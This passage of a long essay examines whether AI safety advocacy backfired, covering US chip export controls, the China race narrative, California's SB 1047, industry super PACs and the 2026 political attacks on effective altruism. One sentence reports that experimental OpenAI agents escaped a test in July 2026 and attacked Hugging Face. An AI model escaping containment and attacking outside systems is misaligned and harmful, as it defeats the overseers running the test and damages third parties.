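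People also disagree about whether controls help or hinder an agreement to pause AI. In 2026, EA Forum user alesziegler asked whether Trump's relaxation of the controls might be good for humanity. A commenter who works on export control policy said no, because China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing. The commenter compared giving up the advantage first to handing over weapons before an arms treaty instead of as part of one. The commenter also thought that the controls had already done most of their diplomatic damage to the United States and that easing them would not undo it.

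Alesziegler replied that a deal requires both leverage and trust, and that the United States has plenty of leverage over China but China trusts it very little. A larger American lead could make a deal harder, since an equal limit would require Americans to give up more. On this view, that may help explain why the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. Alesziegler would have offered China an international framework first and threatened controls only if it refused.

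Grunewald, another participant, doubted that easing the controls unilaterally would make a deal to pause much more likely. He also thought that no deal was much more likely than a deal, and that the controls would be very useful without one.

This disagreement depends largely on what American governments would do with the leverage, and there is some evidence. Biden imposed the controls without offering to lift them in return for a limit on AI. Trump has bargained with them, but over trade. In August 2025, according to The Wire China, his administration dropped a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Neither president has tried to use the controls to obtain a safety agreement, though a future one might.

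### Entente, and arguing from the race

Amodei made the controls central to a broader plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called the plan the "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft by someone at RAND. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, as the stick, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their support, as the carrot. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain.

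The plan differs from a simple race because it ends with an offer, but it still contains almost everything that critics of the controls fear. China would have to watch its rivals gain overwhelming military power and trust them to be generous afterwards. The Cairo Review predicts "a rude awakening" for advocates of this approach, and points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The plan also assumes that the democracies can control the AI they build in a hurry, which Katzke and Futerman doubted in the case of a Manhattan Project.

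Anthropic has maintained this position. In May 2026 it published *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which recommended tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. In the better of its two scenarios, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China and sets the rules.

Other people in the community argue for controls without wanting a race. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes prolifically about AI, attacked the Trump administration in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) for scrapping a Biden rule on worldwide chip sales. He said he disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival, but that if officials were going to do so, they should at least "try and actually win it".

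Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, called this pair of claims bizarre in a comment under the post. He thought it showed a common mistake he called "jumping down the slippery slope". In his view, people who think in abstractions see events sliding towards a bad outcome and get so annoyed with anyone who isn't sliding that they push. Ngo put *Situational Awareness* in the same category. He asked why trying to win was the least the government could do, when it was the opposite of what would help international cooperation. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who lies under a jammed guillotine and points out how to fix it.

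A commenter called orthonormal defended Mowshowitz, arguing that he was writing for people who believe America should build superintelligence first but who oppose chip controls. Mowshowitz could show them that their premise leads to controls without sharing it himself. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, took Ngo's side more bluntly and said that if the American government was undermining its own position in AI, nobody should interrupt it. Ruthenis added that even selling chips abroad might be good, since the buyers might never use them to pursue AGI. Ruthenis did see one solid argument for keeping chips in Western hands, which was that it would make a later ban on AGI research easier to enforce.

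Orthonormal is right that the argument is valid, but Ngo has the stronger case about the politics. An official who reads that controls are necessary to win the race will probably remember that there is a race to win. The author's private view that nobody should be racing is easily lost, as warnings of danger were.

### What the controls achieved

Chinese chip production did suffer. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (December 2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the top of the market. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Western export controls in the Cold War, cites reports that Chinese chipmakers were short of equipment and getting limited yields of usable chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has called access to chips his company's biggest barrier.

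DeepSeek nevertheless surprised Americans in January 2025 with a cheap model that beat one of OpenAI's best on several tests. Many took this as proof that the controls had failed. According to Fortune (2025), however, DeepSeek had bought large numbers of chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The Biden administration banned those chips a year later, when DeepSeek already had them. DeepSeek's success shows that the first rules had a large gap, but it is much weaker evidence about what a complete ban would have done.

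Smuggling also weakened the controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay by Scott Alexander, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. The bureau that enforces the controls had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, which experts told Alexander was too little. The Wire China reports growing evidence that AI chips are being diverted to China, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is none.

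After the H20 reversal, the government relaxed the rules further. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would approve sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. As the title suggests, Brookings thought that whether to loosen controls depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Some in Congress wanted tighter controls. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several export control bills, and lawmakers were also considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify where their chips are, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

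Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. That is a very short lead, and the controls were meant to make it as large as possible. But following takes fewer resources than leading, and the estimate rests on benchmark scores and excludes any models American companies have built but not released. The gap might also have been smaller, or closed entirely, if China had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips from 2022 onwards. The controls seem to have slowed China somewhat, but they did not provide the years of safety that would best justify the diplomatic harm they caused.

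The prediction that export controls would start a race has also come only partly true. The controls have done more to strengthen the belief in Washington that there is a race than to make Beijing pursue AGI. They clearly escalated the trade conflict, since China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. But by 2026 the Chinese government had not moved to concentrate the country's computing power in a single project, which any state-led attempt at AGI would need. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it.

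That may change as Chinese companies improve. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong thread, one participant thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. Another participant, the safety campaigner Connor Leahy, had once said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He replied that this was true when he said it, since only Americans were stoking the race then, but that they had since talked it into existence.

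### Do safety rules or chips matter more to the American lead?

Alexander argued that selling advanced chips to China could shrink America's lead in AI far more than safety laws would, although opponents of regulation often say that it would hand victory to China. He estimated that the safety laws under discussion in late 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of laws perhaps another 1%. The tests would cost only about a thousandth as much as the training, but people at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost far more. If America could train a model 10 times bigger than China's best before such laws, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger afterwards (10 ÷ 1.02). Selling advanced chips to China could cut that advantage to about 2 times.

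Alexander also suggests that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one or two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, a 2% cost shortens it by log₁₀(1.02) ≈ 0.0086 of one or two years, or three to six days. Cutting the advantage from 10 times to 2 times shortens the lead by log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7 of the same period, or roughly 8 to 17 months.

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan replied that nobody can measure the burden of regulation this way. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the company down by far more than that. He argued that safety rules would likewise add meetings, caution and legal doubt, and might put off the most talented young engineers. He also doubted that China would remain content to follow.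 If its leaders came to believe in superintelligence, they could redirect enormous sums quickly.

Krishnan is probably right that the true cost exceeds 2%. But on the same assumptions, even a 20% cost would shorten the lead by one to two months, much less than chip sales would. Krishnan did not really dispute that ranking, and thought chip embargoes were "probably good, even though it helps Huawei". His objection is strongest if a few weeks could decide the outcome, as they might if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

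The ending of Alexander's essay may be its most revealing part on the question of backfire. He tells readers who worry about China that people in AI safety "actually want to win the race", because anyone who understands superintelligence will not want dictators to have it. In a note he says that he accepts the idea of a race only for the purposes of the essay. Ngo had complained about just this kind of argument a few months earlier. It defends safety rules quite effectively while offering the community's help in beating China.

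### What people in China have said

The day after the rules came out, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. She complained about trade and Chinese companies and did not mention AI safety.

Later criticism has been more specific. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, Liang and Hu (2026) faulted Anthropic for urging Washington to slow China down rather than calling for dialogue and cooperation. According to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. State media and prominent academics have obvious reasons to oppose the controls, so their statements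 are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do without the controls.

People in China who want safety rules offer better evidence. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that Trump's AI Action Plan had made life very hard for those in China who argue for guardrails, because it opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant was complaining about American language, not chips, but the export controls are the main step the United States has taken to back up that language.

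Zilan Qian, who writes about Chinese AI, thinks that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of AI safety in China, where people can reasonably conclude that "safety" is a euphemism for containment. She describes American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on the controls and assumed the colleagues would approve, since everybody wants to avoid extinction. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* sets out her argument and replies to it.

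The reply in Silicon Ranch concedes much of this. It argues that the controls reduce the danger by limiting how many people have powerful AI, but admits that they also determine who those people are. It also accepts that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to help with the controls. As a compromise, it proposes that the United States stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, with checks for dangerous uses. The author expects China to find this condescending, though still better than the present arrangement.

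The controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. Their first meeting on AI followed two rounds of restrictions, and Biden tightened the controls again within weeks of his agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks came after Trump had loosened the controls, which fits the view that easing them builds trust. But the two sides had a more pressing reason to meet after Mythos showed what an AI hacker could do.

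## Did the community's lobbying provoke a hostile political reaction?

Lobbying can also backfire by making enemies. The AI safety community asked governments to restrict some of the richest companies in the world, and people in the United States came to associate the community with one party shortly before the other took power. Its opponents then raised about $100 million for elections and found allies in the White House. The lobbying helped provoke this reaction, but the opponents already had most of their aims and arguments. They have also changed policy less than their spending and language suggest.

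The lobbying backfired only if the reaction to it left AI policy less careful than it would have been if nobody had lobbied. When Trump repealed Biden's executive order in January 2025, the people who had worked on it lost what they had gained, but this does not by itself show a backfire, because federal rules mostly went back to what they had been before October 2023.

### How AI safety became a partisan cause

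The community's advisers mostly worked with whoever held office, which from 2021 to January 2025 meant Biden's officials. Politico's 2023 investigation gave critics a list of names, grants and congressional offices, and Cruz relied on its reporting the next year when he questioned RAND about Biden's order. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. The platform did not mention extinction or effective altruism.

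The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen provides some of the best evidence that safety policy pushed money towards Trump. He said in late 2024 that his meetings with Biden's officials that spring had helped persuade him to endorse Trump. By his account, the officials described a future with only a few large AI companies under close government control. He also disliked Biden's policies on tax and cryptocurrency, so AI was only one of his reasons.

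Andreessen was hostile before those meetings. In June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared believers in AI catastrophe to a cult, suggested that some executives wanted rules to protect themselves from competitors, and named a Chinese victory in AI as the greatest danger. Trump's allies were using all three arguments in 2026. The public warnings of spring 2023 did provoke Andreessen's essay, but he made these arguments before Biden signed anything.

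### California's SB 1047

The community's most ambitious attempt at a law was California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

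Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic gave it qualified support after Wiener weakened it. The fight therefore split both Democrats and AI companies, rather than simply setting Republicans against Democrats.

Opponents argued that the bill would help China. They said that if American companies feared lawsuits over models that anyone could download and alter, they might stop releasing them, and developers around the world would build on Chinese models. OpenAI argued that rules with such large effects on competitiveness and national security should come from the federal government. Some also warned that start-up founders could go to jail, although the criminal penalty was for lying to the state, and lawmakers removed it.

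The worry about downloadable models was reasonable, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek gained ground in such models even though the bill failed. Technology companies had used the China argument against regulation long before SB 1047. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The bill gave companies another occasion to make this argument, and probably spread the race narrative a little further.

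Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base his decision on concerns about China.

Polls on the bill depended heavily on who paid for them. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% of Californians for it and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% for and 46% against, using wording that mentioned fines on small start-ups and orders from state bureaucrats. Few voters can have had firm opinions about the bill if a change of wording moved them that far.

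Wiener tried again, and in September 2025 Newsom signed his SB 53. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, a similar law. Both are weaker than SB 1047, mainly because they do not create the same liability for catastrophes. But California had no such law before Wiener's first attempt, and the fight over SB 1047 seems to have made a modest law easier to pass.

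### The loss of neutral standing

SB 1047 may have done more lasting damage to the reputations of the people who argued for it. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht argued that the community's early success had depended on giving politicians their first impression of AI. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, and few experts could explain it, so those who could were able to include a warning. Rishi Sunak met such experts repeatedly before he founded Britain's safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit.

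Leicht wrote that by 2025 politicians believed they understood AI and had heard the main arguments about it. They also knew more about the people making those arguments. An aide could find in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and AI safety already had a reputation as Biden-era regulation. A Republican who heard a new case for it would suspect that Democrats had wanted the same thing a year earlier.

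Leicht thought the community had too little political power to make up for losing its reputation for neutrality. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules, but did not care enough to vote on them. Democrats had not made the rules part of their programme and barely objected when Vance disowned AI safety in Paris. The rules were also too costly and controversial to pass quietly with votes from both parties. Leicht described the cause as "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough to benefit when Democrats won.

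Leicht called for a new strategy but spent most of the essay on what to avoid. In Leicht's view, advocates should not rename AI safety "AI security" while asking for the same things, because officials would notice. They also should not chase small victories in state legislatures or join forces with opponents of data centres, because their enemies would blame them for every unpopular result. Leicht suggested that they might even distance themselves from some AI bills to rebuild their credibility.

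One reader compared the AI safety community to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s. Those scientists relied on their expertise, and people stopped seeing them as objective advisers when equally qualified colleagues disputed the case for a ban. But the Senate approved a partial test ban in 1963, so advocates can succeed after losing their reputation for neutrality.

Leicht was right about the loss of neutrality, as the political attacks of 2026 showed. His political forecast was less accurate. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, although he recognised that an accident could change the politics. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. By autumn Democrats across the country were campaigning against the AI industry, mostly over data centres, an issue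 he had told the community to avoid.

### The industry's money

The companies and investors who opposed state laws turned to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes their aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors included Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

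Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI networks followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward friends and punish critics. Cryptocurrency companies built Fairshake to fight ordinary financial regulation, and they faced no comparable movement warning of catastrophe from their products. This precedent suggests that the AI networks were not simply retaliating for SB 1047. AI companies had far more money at stake and would probably have done something similar without the AI safety community, though perhaps later and against different people.

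The industry's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and ran for Congress in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did little to help the industry. The race may have frightened other legislators, but they also saw that safety advocates could outspend the industry.

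The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the most expensive of these, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

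Republicans had a terrible year in general, losing more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026), so AI cannot explain all of their defeats. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win Congress. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and has an interest in reporting a large number. Most of the advertisements concerned the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself, so the public had turned against the industry largely without the community's help.

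### The campaign against effective altruism

The administration's attacks peaked in September 2026. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon made similar calls. Two days later Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that he said pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In other posts he compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia and to the "Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

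Trump's officials blamed effective altruism. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) describes the online side of this effort. Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, a complaint that echoed his fight with Anthropic.

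A Trump political adviser also wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' concern for animals. The adviser also counted Amodei among the movement's founders, though Amodei denies belonging to it.

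The community's years in Washington made these attacks easier. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. The network did include such officials, and Open Philanthropy had paid for much of it. People around the White House also complained to Curi and Caputo that Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals".

But the link to the community's lobbying is easy to exaggerate. The immediate provocation came from the heads of AI companies. Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had favoured rapid AI development from the start and was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. Trump had other reasons to dislike the warnings, including a stock market that depended on AI and a race with China that he believed he was winning. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*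 (2026), Basu describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as a durable marriage of convenience. An administration with those interests would have opposed strict rules whoever proposed them.

Effective altruism also has enemies on the left, which makes it harder to attribute the hostility to the community's ties to Biden. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The White House memo describes almost the opposite, a fringe group that cares more about foreigners and animals than about Americans.

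### The charge of a corporate plot

Another accusation is that AI companies invented or exaggerated the danger for profit. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His version is harder to reconcile with a profit motive, because rules that bankrupted the big companies would be unlikely to enrich them.

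In his reply of October 2026, Alexander distinguished three forms of the charge. The first is that frightening claims advertise the product, since an AI that could kill everyone could surely manage a company's paperwork. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture. Alexander argued that such plots would be very stupid, and cited the survey of AI researchers and the careers of individuals. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Amodei worked in the industry.

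But Amodei can sincerely fear superintelligence and still favour laws that Anthropic would find easiest to obey. Anthropic's support for Public First makes the suspicion of self-interest harder to dismiss, even though the company stipulated that the millions it gave to an associated non-profit could not be spent on elections.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a conservative student publication at Stanford, accuses the effective altruism (EA) movement itself. It traces the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to slow AI to two non-profits that helped to organise it, Guidelight and Encode. Both have ties to EA through their staff or funders. Wang also thinks it telling that two congressmen who introduced AI bills within days of the Hugging Face attack had accepted donations from Anthropic.

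The connections are mostly on public record. They show that people with shared funders and aims acted quickly when an accident helped their case, as most lobbies do, but not that anyone misled the public about the accident. Page Hedley of Guidelight is one of Wang's main suspects, but Alexander's reply cites Hedley's experience in the community's defence. In 2017 Amodei hired Hedley to advise OpenAI, and Hedley proposed that AI companies cooperate to avoid a catastrophic race. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Whether Hedley's career looks like part of a long conspiracy or the result of a long-held conviction depends mainly on whether one thinks the danger is real.

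### Did the reaction change policy?

The industry's clearest goal was federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December congressional leaders also left pre-emption out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He could not repeal the laws himself. Leading the Future was still campaigning for pre-emption at the 2026 midterms.

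These votes count against the idea that the community had provoked an unstoppable opponent. They are weaker evidence of support for the community's own views. Many senators wanted to protect children, artists and consumers, and most of the roughly 1,000 AI bills that states considered in 2025 had nothing to do with extinction. Because of those other bills, the companies would have wanted pre-emption even without SB 1047. Technology companies had already spent years asking Congress to override state privacy laws, after California passed one in 2018.

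Not all Republicans followed Trump, either. Hawley had backed licences for advanced AI in 2023, and Jay Obernolte, one of the two congressmen in Wang's story, is a Republican. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced a revised version of his FRONTIER Act on the same day that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. But Congress had passed neither bill by mid-September and seemed deadlocked. The hostile reaction may have contributed to the deadlock, since Republicans who vote for safety rules now risk the president calling them part of a conspiracy.

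The administration's conduct was less hostile to safety than its language. Three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, he asked the NSA to help test models for their ability to hack, and his officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In his September posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He seems to have accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands but rejected the idea that it could escape everyone's control. The community's lobbying may have made officials less willing to listen to warnings about misalignment, but it did not stop them from acting on the risk of cyberattacks.

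The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that political hostility affected policy, because it pushed aside a cautious supplier. Judge Lin ruled that the treatment was retaliation. But the Pentagon wanted the same terms from every company, so hostility explains the severity of the punishment better than it explains the demand that led to it.

The campaign did not reassure the public either. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. The Hugging Face incident and the executives' warnings are more likely causes of that growth than the attacks. Leicht's objection that people may fear something without voting on it also still applies.

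Trump softened his tone after the midterms. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His condition was that the guardrails not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and Reuters said it was unclear how far his new openness went.

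## Would governments have pursued AI anyway?

The most common defence against the charge of backfire is that governments would have pursued AI whatever the AI safety community did. The defence is strong for military use and competition with China, both of which had begun by 2017, when few officials had met anyone from the community. It is weaker for a race to AGI, an idea that members of the community did much to spread. Even a government that was bound to act eventually might have acted later or with a different purpose.

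### State interest before the community had reach

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, created a team to bring machine learning into military operations. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he wrote that the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and that it had to "move much faster". Analysts could not keep up with drone footage of the war against Islamic State, so Work told the team to label the video, train software to pick out objects in it, and put new versions into service in 90-day sprints. The Department of Defense later said the software would start with 38 classes of object.

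Work did not mention AGI or any danger from AI itself. An officer with millions of hours of video and too few people to watch it has enough reason to buy software that can find trucks in the footage.

China's government had started a little earlier, issuing an *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in May 2016. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the much more ambitious *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in which it called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core industry was to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results.

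The council justified all this partly by saying that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to protect their security and competitiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) notes that less than two months later Vladimir Putin declared that "whoever becomes the leader in this field will rule the world", and that in January 2018 the Pentagon named AI as a key technology in its National Defense Strategy. Putin was telling Russian students in 2017 much the same thing that Casey Mock would later blame rationalists for teaching officials, that whoever controlled AI would control the future.

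Governments also had domestic and bureaucratic motives for pursuing AI. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) warned against reading the Chinese plan as a bid for world domination. Rogier Creemers wrote that it was "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list of wishes for Santa. He thought Chinese officials cared most about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan reflected the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and could stay relevant by tying its programmes to AI. Ministries everywhere compete for budgets in this way, so a technology that had begun to work would have found official sponsors even if nobody had warned about it.

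In August 2018, before CSET existed, Congress created the National Security Commission on AI as part of the annual defence bill. The secretaries of defense and commerce and senior members of both parties in Congress chose the commissioners, according to a press release reproduced by EPIC (2020), a privacy group that sued the commission for its records.

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, or about 31% a year. Officials prepare these requests long in advance, so most of the 2024 request predated the public warnings of spring 2023. But the $1.8 billion was only about 0.2% of the $842 billion that the Pentagon asked for that year. These figures suggest that the American military would have bought AI without hearing about superintelligence, but not that it would have tried to build superintelligence.

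### Companies sold the race too

Officials also heard about a race from people with something to sell. Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a longer paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues published in April 2026. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid The Atlantic to run an article describing a contest at least as important as the space race. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

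Suppliers to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

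Other companies used the race with China to resist regulation. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a lobbying group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Marc Andreessen has said that people in Washington who favour regulating AI change their position once he brings up China. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

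All this lobbying indirectly supports the defence, because it suggests that governments needed some persuading but that companies would have persuaded them without the community's help. The companies had more money and had found an argument that worked. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

The companies' influence was not wholly separate from the safety community's, though. OpenAI's founders took their interest in AGI partly from the community, and Open Philanthropy was funding the company in the year of Altman's reported pitch. A story about a Chinese AGI project could worry only officials who thought AGI was possible, and the community had worked hard to make that idea respectable. Palantir and Scale are better evidence that governments would have pursued AI anyway. They sold software that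 helped soldiers use data, and would have wanted Pentagon contracts even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

### Winning without believing in AGI

Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near but still wanted to win the AI race, which they saw largely as a competition for customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese.

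Others had different reasons for speed. Lawfare quotes Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes AI will be very powerful. It also quotes Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The safety community's vocabulary had evidently reached the Pentagon, where Hegseth used it to describe a risk he considered acceptable.

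The officials who doubted AGI are probably the best evidence that governments would have pursued AI anyway. The race narrative began before most officials had heard of AGI, and it persisted among later officials who did not believe in AGI. The safety community's ideas had the most influence between those two periods. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT appeared, people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. All three beliefs had circulated in the community for years. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

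Both administrations wanted to beat China, but Biden's officials restricted chip sales because they thought computing power might be decisive. Sacks wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips. Without the AI safety community, the United States might have had much the same rivalry with China but looser export controls.

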